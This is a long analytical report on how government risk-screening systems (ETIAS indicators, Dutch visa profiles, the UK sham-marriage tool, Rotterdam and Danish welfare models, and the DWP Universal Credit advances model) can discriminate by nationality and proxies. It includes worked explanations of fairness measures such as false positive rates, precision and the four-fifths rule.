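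Article 33 does not specify how far above average a rate must be to count as abnormal. Because the statistics include refusals, the feedback loop from the British streaming tool could recur. Overstaying records would be a sounder label than refusals.

The indicators may use age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education, and job group. They may never rely on sex or age alone. Nor may they use "information revealing" colour, race, ethnic or social origin, genetic features, language, opinions, religion, trade union membership, membership of a national minority, property, birth, disability or sexual orientation. Several of the permitted inputs reveal forbidden ones:

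| Permitted input | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Nationality | language, ethnic origin, and birth, since most people get their nationality at birth |
| City of residence | ethnic origin, religion, membership of a national minority |
| Level of education | social origin, and ethnic origin where one group leaves school earlier |
| Job group | social origin, and to some extent property |
| Age range and sex | little by themselves |

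Lejla, another invented traveller, has a Serbian passport and lives in Novi Pazar. About 80 per cent of the city's residents are Bosniaks, a mostly Muslim minority who make up just over 2 per cent of Serbia's population. If travellers resemble the population, about 2 in every 100 people picked out by an indicator for Serbian nationality would be Bosniaks. If the Central Unit adds "lives in Novi Pazar", the figure rises to about 80. Both inputs are on the permitted list, but using them together is close to asking travellers their ethnicity.

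Whether this indicator would be legal depends on what "revealing" means. On a narrow reading, it covers only data that directly record the forbidden fact, such as a form field for religion. But the permitted list already excludes such fields, so the ban would add almost nothing. On a wide reading, it covers anything from which an official could infer the forbidden fact. The EU's Court of Justice read data protection law this way in 2022, when it held that a spouse's name can reveal sexual orientation. But in ETIAS, the wide reading would rule out nationality, which lawmakers expressly allowed.

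A workable middle course is for the Central Unit to measure how much an indicator reveals beyond nationality. It could divide a minority's share among the people the indicator picks out by its share among all travellers of that nationality. For Bosniaks, this ratio is about 35 for Novi Pazar and would be 1 for a job group that picked them out in proportion to their numbers. Census tables would often be enough for a rough test, so nobody would have to ask Lejla about her ethnicity. The test would not settle how high a ratio is too high, and it would miss minorities whom no census counts.

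The court's ruling on airline passenger data supports looking at the effects of screening criteria. In Ligue des droits humains (C-817/19, decided in June 2022), a Belgian human rights group challenged the EU directive under which police screen passengers against fixed criteria. The court upheld the directive but read it narrowly. The ban on discriminatory criteria covers indirect discrimination, so neutral wording is not enough. The court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human review, partly because it might be impossible to explain a match to the passenger. The judges noted that at least five out of six matches in 2018 and 2019 were found to be wrong when a person checked them. The case was not about ETIAS, but the ETIAS law and the directive use similar language. A court that took the same approach would probably reject an indicator for Serbians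 from Novi Pazar.

Before a case gets that far, the main safeguard is the ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board. According to Frontex, its five members come from Frontex's rights office, the agency's consultative forum, two data protection bodies, and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The board's first guidance note is Frontex's *The risk for discrimination in the context of the ETIAS screening rules*. Riehle (2025), in *Protecting Applicants' Rights Ahead of ETIAS Launch*, describes a later note on what a rejected traveller needs to go to court, including clear reasons, access to the file, and openness about any profiling behind the decision. These protections would help Lejla only if the reasons mentioned the indicator she had matched.

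The officials who oversee the indicators may ask the ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board for its opinion on them, but the board can only advise. It has at least been working on the right questions. In June 2025, according to the FRA's *ETIAS Fundamental Rights Guidance Board meets*, members discussed criteria for assessing indicators in advance. In April 2026 they discussed evaluations both before and after use, the FRA reported.

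Nobody can yet check the results, because ETIAS is not running. It was due to launch in late 2026, but in August Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported an indefinite delay. Corry (2026), in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*, attributes the delay to the Entry/Exit System, the EU's register of border crossings, which is also meant to supply the overstaying statistics. In mid-October there was still no launch date, and Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*, thought a start in 2026 unlikely.

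### The Dutch visa profiles

If Ama's sister is marrying in the Netherlands, Ama's application will go through the foreign ministry's Informatie Ondersteund Beslissen (IOB), or information-supported decision-making, which already works much as ETIAS is supposed to. IOB checks whether the ministry or its partner agencies hold information about the applicant, sponsor or employer, and compares the application with profiles drawn from past cases. It then recommends a fast, regular or intensive track.

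Lighthouse Reports' *Whistleblower reveals Netherlands' use of secret and potentially illegal algorithm* draws on leaked documents to describe profiles that used nationality, sex and age. One profile covered Surinamese men aged 26 to 40 who applied in Paramaribo, and another covered unmarried Nepalese men aged about 35 to 40 who wanted a tourist visa. Officials on the intensive track may investigate at length, and applicants can wait months. In March 2023 officers refused 33 per cent of applications on this track and 3.5 per cent on the normal one.

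The ministry's own data protection officer had been warning about the system since at least 2021, and told the ministry to "immediately stop" profiling applicants partly by nationality and then treating them unequally on that basis. The ministry carried on, saying that the software helped it to centralise work and reduced the influence of caseworkers' prejudices, and that three outside experts had found the use of nationality proportionate.

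The fullest defence is a minister's written answer of April 2024, published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, in *Vragen van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2024). According to the minister, the profiles never use nationality by itself, a track only indicates how much work a file is likely to need, and officers can refuse a visa only on the grounds in the EU's Visa Code.

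Nationality can still decide whether someone matches a profile that also uses place of application or age. A Surinamese man of 30 who applies in Paramaribo matches the profile, but a man who differs from him only in nationality does not. In 2023 the Court of Appeal in The Hague forbade the Dutch border police to select travellers for checks partly because of their ethnicity, even when officers also considered other factors, though the law treats distinctions by nationality more leniently.

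The ministry had commissioned two bias tests. The first, by a government IT team called the Rijks ICT Gilde, analysed about 2.5 million applications. The ministry rejected the team's report, complaining that it had studied the link between the tracks and officers' decisions, which the ministry was already monitoring, and had wrongly treated the intensive track as a prediction that an applicant was dishonest. A Canadian company, SigmaRed, then analysed a dataset of similar size and found no disproportionate discrimination by age, marital status, sex or nationality, with the exception of Yemenis. They scored 0.52 on its measure, on which anything outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 counted as possible bias.

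The minister explained the exception by pointing out that 2.02 per cent of Yemenis with a short-stay visa had later claimed asylum, compared with 0.17 per cent for all other nationalities together. Even so, about 98 of every 100 Yemenis who got a visa did not claim asylum, and claiming it is lawful.

The clean result for everyone else offers limited reassurance. From the minister's description, the test seems to have compared how often a nationality appeared in the risk profiles with how often officers had refused it. Suppose officers refused 30 per cent of applicants from one country and 10 per cent from another, and the software puts 60 per cent and 20 per cent of them on the intensive track. Applicants from the first country are three times as likely to be put on that track, but a test of this kind would find no problem because each share is twice the matching refusal rate. It can detect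 profiles that are harsher than past officers were, but it can't show whether those officers were fair.

SigmaRed also considered error rates irrelevant because, it reasoned, the software only sorts applications and so can't sort them wrongly. But according to the ministry's figures, two-thirds of the applicants on the intensive track got their visa after closer checks, which is something close to an error rate.

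To rule out confirmation bias, the ministry gave 42 officers the same six invented applications, but attached different tracks to them for different groups of officers. The track made no significant difference to their decisions. This is better evidence than approval rates because only the track varied. But the trial was small. If every officer decided all six cases, there were 252 decisions, or about 84 per track, and a 10-percentage-point effect could easily have gone unnoticed. The officers were also doing an exercise, without a queue of real files waiting.

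The minister added that the refusal rate on the intensive track had fallen from almost 56 per cent in 2017 to about 33 per cent, which is evidence against a loop that keeps pushing refusals up. But a list can sustain itself without rising refusals, as in the invented example of nationalities A and B, where the rates stayed the same every year. The refusal rate would also fall if the ministry put more low-risk people on the intensive track.

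The Dutch government's public Algorithm Register has an entry on IOB, *Information Supported Decision*, last changed in March 2025. It lists IOB as in use and describes it as simple if-then rules. It gives the purpose of the trip and the place of application as examples of what a profile contains, and the complete list of data is in a separate factsheet. The ministry describes the impact as "minimal" because the recommendation is never a ground for refusal. The data protection assessment is not public, and the entry records the human rights assessment as both done and still to come.

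### Leaving nationality out of the marriage checks

A ministry that wants to avoid these arguments can remove nationality from the inputs. Britain's Home Office says it did this with its tool for finding sham marriages, in which a couple marry only to get round immigration rules. The Upper Tribunal's *Public Law Project v Information Commissioner* (2024) describes the tool in detail. When one partner lacks settled status, the registrar usually has to refer the couple to the Home Office. In England and Wales, software then checks the couple against eight criteria. A couple who pass can marry after the normal 28 days' notice. If they fail, the Home Office extends the notice period and investigates them.

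Only three of the eight criteria are public: unusual behaviour noticed by the registrar, the number of trips the couple have taken together, and the difference between their ages. The Home Office has quite a good case for using these. Couples who have often flown together probably do have a relationship, and registrars meet many couples, so they should be able to recognise unusual behaviour. The developers used only the age gap, not either partner's age.

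The results still differ sharply by nationality. The First-tier Tribunal's *Public Law Project v The Information Commissioner* (2023) summarises a graph from the Home Office's equality assessment, in which between 20 and 25 per cent of couples with a Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian or Albanian partner failed, compared with about 15 per cent for Pakistani partners and 10 per cent for Indian ones. Reports of the assessment conflict about whether nationality is an input. The tribunal heard evidence that it is not a criterion, but the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Home Office algorithm to detect sham marriages may contain built-in discrimination* reported that triage uses nationality data, though nationality alone does not determine the outcome.

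A gap of this size can arise even if the tool doesn't use nationality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 per cent of couples with a partner from country C have rarely travelled together, against 20 per cent for country D, perhaps because people from C need visas for most trips. The tool fails 30 per cent of couples who have rarely travelled together and 5 per cent of the rest, whatever their passports. Then 20 per cent of C couples fail (18 per cent who have rarely travelled together plus 2 per cent who have travelled more), against 10 per cent of D couples (6 plus 4). The tool treats couples with the same travel history alike, but C couples as a group are twice as likely as D couples to face an investigation.

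Whether that is unfair depends partly on whether rare travel is as good a sign of a sham among the C couples as among the D couples. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, gave evidence to the tribunal on this question. A large age gap might be associated with sham marriages in most of the population but be ordinary in a minority's genuine marriages, and a model tuned for overall accuracy would then make more mistakes about the minority. One remedy he mentioned is to put nationality back in so the model can learn a separate pattern for each group. Binns also listed ways officials' biases could enter the tool. Registrars choose some of the couples to refer, describe the behaviour of all of them, and pass the cases to investigators whose past findings served as labels.

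The Home Office could answer that couples with a Greek or Romanian partner may really have included more shams, and none of this rules that out. When the developers trained the model in 2018–19, marrying an EU citizen in Britain could bring a residence right under EU law. The Public Law Project (PLP), the legal charity that brought the case, said there was no evidence for such differences other than the tool's own results.

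Investigations could supply some evidence. According to openDemocracy's *Thousands of couples face 'humiliating' Home Office sham marriage checks*, registrars referred 107,432 cases between 2016 and 2022. The Home Office extended the notice period for about 15,000 of them and found 1,319 shams, so more than nine in ten investigations did not find one. The figures include years before the current tool, which dates from 2019. The Home Office also deported 2,211 people after referrals, many of them apparently for other immigration offences.

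The Home Office did not regard the different failure rates as indirect discrimination. The equality assessment called them "a record of those nationalities involved". Binns answered that they were indirect discrimination unless someone could justify them, and that he knew of no justification from the Home Office. The First-tier Tribunal accepted that there would be "some indirect discrimination", but it said this in a freedom of information case, so the remark did not make the tool unlawful.

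PLP had asked for the remaining criteria and lost twice. The first tribunal thought that people planning sham marriages would adapt their behaviour or answers if they knew the criteria. It also doubted that disclosure would help anyone understand the discrimination, since some of it might come from the registrars' referrals, and it suggested judicial review as another route. In 2024 the Upper Tribunal found no legal error in this decision. PLP's experts had argued that people can't easily fake some characteristics and that the weights would stay secret anyway. The judge, who had seen the criteria in a closed session, said the experts had paid too little attention to organised criminals who lie or choose suitable couples.

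Some criteria are probably easy to fake, but a couple who take the tribunal's advice and go to judicial review will have to argue about whether eight inputs are justified when they know only three. Binns's evidence suggests a way to narrow the dispute. Outsiders need the results by group to look for indirect discrimination, and they also need the list of inputs, but not the weights, to judge whether it is justified. The Home Office published results for a handful of nationalities and withheld most of the list. When it released the age gap, it said this was the only criterion that touched on a protected characteristic. That is a sensible check for direct discrimination, but a criterion can disadvantage people of a particular nationality without mentioning nationality.

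In February 2023 PLP also sent the Home Office a formal letter threatening judicial review of the tool itself, on grounds including indirect discrimination, breach of the equality duty and excessive secrecy. PLP pointed out that the Home Office did not appear to have sought a minister's authorisation. A visa system that uses nationality openly can rely on one. If the marriage tool has none, the Home Office must justify its unequal results, so leaving nationality out may have given the Home Office more to prove.

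### Language in Rotterdam's welfare model

The Rotterdam welfare office used an input that ETIAS forbids. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a machine learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 benefit recipients and referred the highest scorers, about 1,000 a year, for investigation. Some investigators visited people's homes and reportedly counted the toothbrushes. The city gave Lighthouse Reports the model and its code, and accidentally the training data, so the journalists could experiment on the model.

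The model had 315 inputs, and about 20 concerned language, such as which language a person spoke, how good their Dutch was, and whether they had passed the language requirement for benefits. To measure the effect of these inputs, the journalists made two copies of the data, one in which everyone had poor Dutch and one in which everyone had good Dutch, and left everything else unchanged, including age, income and neighbourhood. The model flagged people 2.22 times as often when they had poor Dutch.

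Language doesn't match origin exactly. Some migrants from rich countries speak no Dutch either, but few of them claim municipal benefits. Nationally, 51 per cent of the people on these benefits had a non-Western migration background and 9 per cent a Western one. People who spoke a language besides Dutch were over-represented in the high-risk group by a factor of 1.4, but Turkish speakers were under-represented.

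These ratios measure how language affected the model's scores, but not whether the scores predicted fraud accurately, because the journalists had no record of who had broken the rules. Their data came from the model's training set, in which about half the people had broken a rule, compared with about 21 per cent in a random sample. Some of the altered profiles may also have combined characteristics that rarely occur together. When the journalists repeated the tests on artificial data, the penalty for poor Dutch was larger.

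The language inputs have some justification. The city had to record people's progress in Dutch anyway, because claimants who don't reach the required level can lose benefits. Poor Dutch may also predict the model's label, which counted accidental breaches as well as deliberate ones. Someone who can't read the letters about reporting a new flatmate is more likely to fail to report one. But in that case the useful response would be a phone call in the person's own language. A home visit from a fraud investigator treats a language problem as suspicious conduct. Even with 315 inputs, the city found the model only 50 per cent better than random selection, which is a small gain given the intrusion.

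The Rotterdam Court of Audit had warned the city that using fluency in Dutch as an input could lead to unwanted discrimination, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had concluded that selecting people as high risk by language is indirect discrimination by origin. Rotterdam changed the inputs four times and stopped using the model in 2021 because it could not remove the bias. The city later agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background, though it pointed out that some Dutch-born residents also have poor literacy.

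### Denmark's "foreign affiliation"

Denmark's welfare agency, Udbetaling Danmark, measures something even closer to origin. In *How We Did It*, published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, Amnesty International describes its investigation of the agency's models. "Model Abroad" scores claimants of pensions and child benefits for "foreign affiliation" by assessing their ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. Another model, "Really Single", is used to find people who claim as single but live with a partner. Its inputs include "atypical" living arrangements, which may pick out the multigenerational households common among migrants.

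The agency has a plausible reason to care about ties abroad, since some Danish benefits depend on living in Denmark and a claimant may have moved away without reporting it. Treating ties inside and outside the European Economic Area differently may also have a legal basis, because EU law lets people take certain benefits with them to other member countries. But ties to a country are much weaker evidence of having moved there than travel or address records, and nearly every immigrant from outside Europe has ties abroad. For example, a retired Danish citizen born in Iraq may live in Denmark and phone her sister in Basra every week.

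The Danish authorities dispute parts of Amnesty's findings, and comparing scores by origin would help settle the disagreement. Amnesty asked for the data to do this, but the agency replied that it held no demographic data on the people it had scored and that it routinely overwrote its records of high-risk cases.

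## Measuring equality with fairness formulas

Even if the Danish agency had kept the records that Amnesty asked for, Amnesty would have had to decide what to compare. It could have counted everyone of foreign origin whom the models picked out, or only those who had done nothing wrong. Both are sensible ways to look for unequal treatment, but they can lead to different conclusions about the same software. A *fairness measure* is a formula that compares how a system treats different groups, and most of these formulas start from the same four counts.

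### True and false positives

Suppose a welfare office uses software to flag claims for a fraud check. Suppose also, unrealistically, that we know which claimants are committing fraud. Of the 1,000 claimants from country E, 50 are committing fraud. The software flags 100 of the 1,000, including 30 of those 50.

| | Committing fraud | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 (true positives) | 70 (false positives) | 100 |
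| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 880 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A "positive" is anyone the software flags, and "true" or "false" records whether it was right. The usual measures divide these counts in different ways, and each fits a different idea of equality:

- The *referral rate* is the share of all claimants whom the software flags, here 100 of 1,000, or 10 per cent. Two groups with the same referral rate get the same amount of scrutiny, whether or not fraud is equally common in both.
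- The *false positive rate* is the share of honest claimants whom the software flags, here 70 of 950, or 7.4 per cent. If it is equal, an honest person runs the same risk of a check whichever passport she holds.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged claimants who are committing fraud, here 30 per cent. If it is equal, a flag is equally good evidence against everyone.
- The *false discovery rate* is the share of flagged claimants who are honest, here 70 per cent. It is one minus precision, so two groups that match on one also match on the other.
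- The share of true cases caught is 30 of 50, or 60 per cent. If it is equal, someone committing fraud has the same chance of getting away with it in either group.

People easily mix up the false positive rate and the false discovery rate, because both are calculated from the same 70 honest people who were flagged. If the office announced that it leaves 93 per cent of honest claimants alone, a campaigner could reply that it is wrong about 70 per cent of the people it flags, and both claims would be true.

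### Why the measures conflict

Among 1,000 claimants from country F, 80 are committing fraud, compared with 50 from country E. As before, the software catches 60 per cent of the fraud, and 30 per cent of its flags are right. It therefore flags 160 people, of whom 48 are committing fraud and 112 are honest. Since F has 920 honest claimants, its false positive rate is 12.2 per cent, compared with 7.4 per cent for E.

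This happens with any software of this kind. Let p be the share of a group of N people who are committing fraud. The number of true positives is pN times the share of true cases caught. For every true positive there are (1 − precision)/precision false ones, so at 30 per cent precision there are seven wrong flags for every three right ones. Multiplying these gives the number of honest people whom the software flags, and dividing by all the honest people, (1 − p)N, gives

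false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × share of true cases caught

If two groups have the same precision and the same share of cases caught, the last two terms are identical, so the false positive rates can be equal only if p is equal too. Here p/(1 − p) is 0.053 for E and 0.087 for F, so honest people from F are 1.65 times as likely to be checked as honest people from E.

Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, published this formula in 2017 to explain a dispute about COMPAS, an American tool that grades defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica had shown that COMPAS gave a higher-risk grade to about 45 per cent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 23 per cent of the white ones. Its maker replied that defendants with the same grade reoffended about equally often whatever their race. Both claims were roughly right. Recorded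 reoffending was more common among the Black defendants in the data, so a tool with similar precision for both groups had to have different false positive rates.

In 2016, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result about scores rather than flags. They wanted a score of, say, 20 per cent to mean a 20 per cent chance of guilt in every group. They also wanted the average score among honest people to be the same in every group, and likewise among guilty people. No score can do all of this unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same share of guilty people, p.

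An office could reduce the gap between E and F by raising the threshold for F alone. Suppose the software then flags only 68 honest people from F, lowering the false positive rate to 7.4 per cent, and catches 37 of the 80 people committing fraud. Precision is now 35 per cent for F and 30 per cent for E, and the software catches 46 per cent of the fraud in F and 60 per cent in E. The office is also now treating two people with identical scores differently because of their nationality. In Britain that would normally be direct discrimination against the claimant from E, and the exception for immigration work does not cover benefit checks.

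People who conclude from these results that fairness measures are hopeless go too far. The conflict shrinks with the difference in p. If F's share were 5.5 per cent instead of 8, its false positive rate would be 8.1 per cent, and few people would complain about a gap of less than one percentage point. The conflict also matters less when the software is more precise. At 90 per cent precision, honest claimants from F would still be 1.65 times as likely to be checked as those from E, but only roughly 6 in every 1,000 from F would be checked, compared with 4 from E.

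A more serious problem is that nobody knows p. An office can count its referrals without knowing who committed fraud, but the other measures require knowing who did, and in practice this is usually judged by an official's decision. If officials wrongly find fraud more often in one group, that group's p and the software's precision both look higher than they are.

### The four-fifths rule

After an office chooses a measure, it still has to decide how big a gap matters. With enough cases, almost any difference is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone is unlikely to explain it, even if the difference is small. Many organisations borrow the *four-fifths rule* from American employment guidelines of 1978. Under that rule, if an employer hires one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group, regulators generally treat this as evidence of a problem. As a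 range for the ratio between two groups' rates, the rule gives 0.80 to 1.25 (1 divided by 0.80). The company that tested the Dutch visa profiles used almost the same range.

The rule gives different answers depending on whether the office counts the people who are flagged or the people who are not. The software above flags 16 per cent of people from F and 10 per cent from E, a ratio of 1.6, which is well outside the range. But it leaves 84 per cent of people from F and 90 per cent from E unflagged, a ratio of 0.93, which is well inside. When few people are flagged, as is usual in fraud checks, an office that counted the unflagged people would almost never find a problem.

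### The Universal Credit advances model

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published enough about one model to show how this works in practice. People who claim Universal Credit usually wait about five weeks for their first payment, and those who can't wait can ask for a repayable advance. Ines, an invented Portuguese care worker in Leeds with settled status, has lost her job and asks for an advance to cover the rent.

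Online applications for advances attracted fraud. In 2020 the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending, put the number of suspected fraudulent claims over about 18 months at 100,000, worth between £98 million and £147 million (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). Among other controls, the department introduced a machine learning model, which it has used since May 2022, according to the NAO's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

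The DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in the government's register of algorithms dated December 2025, describes a model trained on the outcomes of past advances. The model estimates the probability that a new request is fraudulent, and the riskiest requests go to an employee, who approves or declines them. The employee sees no risk rating and does not know that the model sent the request. The department also mixes in requests that the model scored as low-risk. These are good safeguards, and Britain's old visa tool had neither. But the department withheld 17 fields of the entry, including the description of the training data and the number of requests the model scores, saying the information could help fraudsters. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* puts the number of requests scored at almost a million a year.

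The department released an 11-page internal fairness analysis only after the Public Law Project (PLP) requested it under freedom of information law. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, though the department saw "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment". Parliament's spending watchdog, the Public Accounts Committee, concluded that the department had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning. The department then promised to publish its analyses, but PLP complained that the department still would not explain how it would decide whether a system was fair.

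### The assessment of July 2025

The DWP's fairness assessment *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers requests for advances from April 2024 to March 2025 and uses two ratios. "Risking disparity" divides a group's referral rate by that of the largest group. "Outcome disparity" does the same with the share of referrals in which an employee refused the advance. The department counts every refusal as a correct referral, so this ratio compares precision. The department calls a ratio below 0.80 or above 1.25 "notable".

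The referral ratio for non-UK nationals compared with UK nationals was 2.27, far outside the range. The ratio for correct referrals (precision) was 0.97, statistically indistinguishable from 1.

The department did not calculate how the wrongful referrals fall, but its figures allow it. If r is the referral rate for UK nationals and q is the share of those referrals that are correct, a UK national's chance of a wrongful referral is r(1 − q). For a non-UK national it is 2.27r(1 − 0.97q). Dividing the second by the first gives

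2.27 × (1 − 0.97q)/(1 − q)

The result is at least 2.27 for any q, because 1 − 0.97q is never smaller than 1 − q. It is 2.29 if a fifth of the referrals of UK nationals are correct, and 2.34 if half are. (The 0.97 is an estimate. If the true ratio were slightly above 1, the result would be slightly below 2.27.) Because most people who ask for an advance are honest, the ratio of false positive rates must be about the same. Someone like Ines, who has done nothing wrong, is more than twice as likely to get a check as an equally honest British claimant. Amsterdam's welfare office chose roughly this kind of measure for its model, to spread wrongful checks evenly.

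The department does not publish q, the model's precision, but other figures give a rough upper limit. The department says the model is 2.9 times as good at finding fraud as a random sample, which it made by combining low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample had come from each group, its fraud rate would be at least half that of the model's referrals, and the model could be at most twice as good. So the department presumably drew the same percentage of each group, which makes the sample representative and precision about 2.9 times the overall fraud rate. The department estimates that fraud and error account for between nothing and £60 million of the £0.8 billion paid in advances, or at most 7.5 per cent. Precision would then be at most about 22 per cent. This estimate is crude because it treats the share of money as the share of requests, but it suggests that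 around four in five referrals were wrong.

The table shows all the department's comparisons except the one for claimants over 65, who made up only 0.1 per cent of the data. The last column applies the calculation above, assuming that a fifth of the comparison group's referrals are correct.

| Group | Compared with | Referral | Correct referral | Wrongful referrals per claimant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
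| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.3 |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.6 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.1 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.4 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 3.1 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| Reported an illness | Did not | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.4 |

### The department's reasoning

The department argues that a fraud model should not aim for equal referral rates, because fraud is not spread evenly across types of claim. It adds that this does not make any group more dishonest. Fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a fraudulent request may resemble the genuine requests of a group whose members have nothing to do with the fraud. This is a plausible account of how a gap in referral rates could arise, but it means that Ines is checked because the circumstances fraudsters invent happen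 to resemble hers.

The department looks for consistency between its two ratios rather than equal referral rates. A result is "good" if both are above 1 or both are below 1, since the model then supposedly refers a group at a rate that matches how common fraud is in it. This confuses precision, the share of fraud among the people the model refers, with p, the share among everyone in the group. In the invented example, F has 1.6 times as much fraud as E, and software that works equally well for both refers F's claimants 1.6 times as often, with the same precision. So under the department's theory, a group with more fraud should have a correct-referral ratio of about 1, but its test doesn't clearly classify that result. This may be why the department describes the 0.97 in two ways. In its results it says that the likelihood for non-UK nationals was "equivalent", but in its conclusions it lists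 them among the groups with a "reduced likelihood" of correct referral.

The test works less well for couples. The model referred couples slightly less often than single claimants, and referrals of couples were correct only about a quarter as often. The department calls this a good outcome because both ratios are below 1. But if a fifth of referrals of single claimants were correct, fewer than 5 per cent of referrals of couples would be correct. Few people would say the model was working effectively if it produced these results for migrants.

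The result for nationality is better for the department than the 2.27 suggests. When referrals of two groups turn out to be right equally often, the same standard of suspicion was usually applied to both. But this inference assumes that the refusals are right, and the employees can still see the claimant's circumstances, though not the score. Suppose they refuse 20 of every 100 referred requests in each group, but 5 of the 20 refusals of non-UK nationals are of honest people who could not produce a foreign document in time. The true precision is then 20 per cent for UK nationals and 15 per cent for the others, but the published ratio is still 1.

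The department already checks some low-risk requests at random, which is the remedy for this sort of problem, and one visa offices lack. It could publish, by nationality, how often employees refused these randomly chosen requests. If they refused non-UK nationals about twice as often in this sample too, real differences in fraud would become a more convincing explanation, though employees' mistakes would also affect this figure. If they refused both groups equally often, it would be hard to explain why the model refers one group 2.27 times as often as the other. The sample may be too small to tell, but the department has not said how big it is.

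### Is it proportionate?

The department concluded that there was "minimal concern" about discrimination and that it was reasonable and proportionate to keep using the model. It gave four main reasons. A human always makes the decision. The model finds fraud about three times as well as random selection. When an employee approves a request that the model referred, the median delay is one day, whereas the department pays most unreferred requests the same day. The department would also retrain the model because it was not working as well as expected for some age groups and for non-UK nationals.

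The delay is short, which counts in the department's favour. But the figure is a median, so it doesn't show how long the longest waits were. It also leaves out people whom an employee wrongly refused, because the department counts their cases as correct referrals. A claimant may ask again after a refusal, and the underlying claim for Universal Credit continues separately, but this helps less if they needed the money for food.

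The model's benefit is harder to see. In a letter to the committee, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, the department's most senior official put the direct savings at less than £5.0 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that employees rejected (Schofield, 2025). If a fifth of referrals were correct throughout, about 28,000 other people were checked and then got their money. The department would not tell Trendall how much the model had cost. Schofield added that improved controls as a whole had indirectly prevented much more fraud. It is reasonable to claim that a fraud check deters fraud, but nobody can say how much of that prevention is due to the model, and Schofield acknowledged that the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure advances fraud exactly.

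Proportionality also depends on the department's alternatives. The assessment rejects two, doing nothing and making every claimant prove everything before payment, but few critics propose either. The useful comparison is with a version of the model that gives up some accuracy to narrow the gap for non-UK nationals. The department would lose little by trying this, since direct savings are below £1.7 million a year. PLP's Caroline Selman told Trendall that the small savings raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate.

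### Nationality and the missing data

The department reports its nationality figures in a part of the analysis reserved for characteristics that the law does not protect. It says that the Equality Act mentions nationality "but it is not a protected characteristic", and that readers can draw no conclusions about protected characteristics from the figures. This is wrong in substance, because section 9 of the Act counts nationality as part of race, which is protected. The category "non-UK nationals" covers many countries, but the same section allows a racial group to consist of several distinct racial groups. A gap of 2.27 is therefore possible evidence of indirect discrimination, which the department has to justify. Its mistake leaves its largest result for migrants out of the results it treats as needing justification.

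Grouping the countries together also hides differences between them. If the model referred half of the non-UK claimants at the same rate as UK nationals and the other half 3.54 times as often, the average would still be 2.27, and Ines couldn't tell from it which half she was in.

The department has no figures for ethnicity, sex, religion or disability. It asks claimants about these in an optional questionnaire and analyses a characteristic only if at least 70 per cent of the relevant group have answered. Fewer than 70 per cent of the people the model referred answered, so by its own account the department tested only one protected characteristic, age. The 70 per cent rule is sensible, because people who skip the questions may differ from those who answer. But it leaves the department with the least information about the people the model affects most. In evidence that Trendall quotes, Amnesty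 warned that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

The department could get the data by surveying a few hundred randomly chosen people it refers and the same number it doesn't, then following up with those who don't reply. It could also test the model on copies of real claims changed in one respect, as journalists did with Rotterdam's model. Doing neither would be risky after the Court of Appeal's ruling against South Wales Police.

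### What happened in 2026

One regulator, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), did look into the model. It protects the rights of citizens of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein who are covered by Britain's withdrawal agreements, including Ines. The IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that its staff visited the department and saw classified information, which satisfied them that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. The IMA concluded that the citizens it protects were not at increased risk of disadvantage, and on 6 August 2026 it decided to take no further action.

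The classified material may well support the IMA's conclusion. The published reasons don't establish it, because a model can produce a gap of 2.27 without using nationality, as the failure rates in the marriage checks suggest. EU citizens may also have done better than other foreigners, which would reconcile the IMA's conclusion with the assessment, but confirming this would require a separate figure for EU citizens. Claimants from countries such as Nigeria or India are outside the IMA's remit.

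The promised retraining follows from the department's own rule that it retrains the model if a fairness assessment identifies disparities. In April 2026, Trendall expected details in an "effectiveness assessment" later that year. The DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July and published by the Public Accounts Committee on 3 September, concerns that assessment. An effectiveness assessment differs from a fairness assessment because a retrained model could find more fraud and still refer non-UK nationals more than twice as often. Judging whether the department has kept its promise therefore requires a new pair of ratios for the same groups.

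In October an MP asked how many claims AI or machine learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and what the rates were for each protected characteristic. The minister gave no rates and replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That can be true of the advances model only if an employee's check before payment does not count as an investigation.

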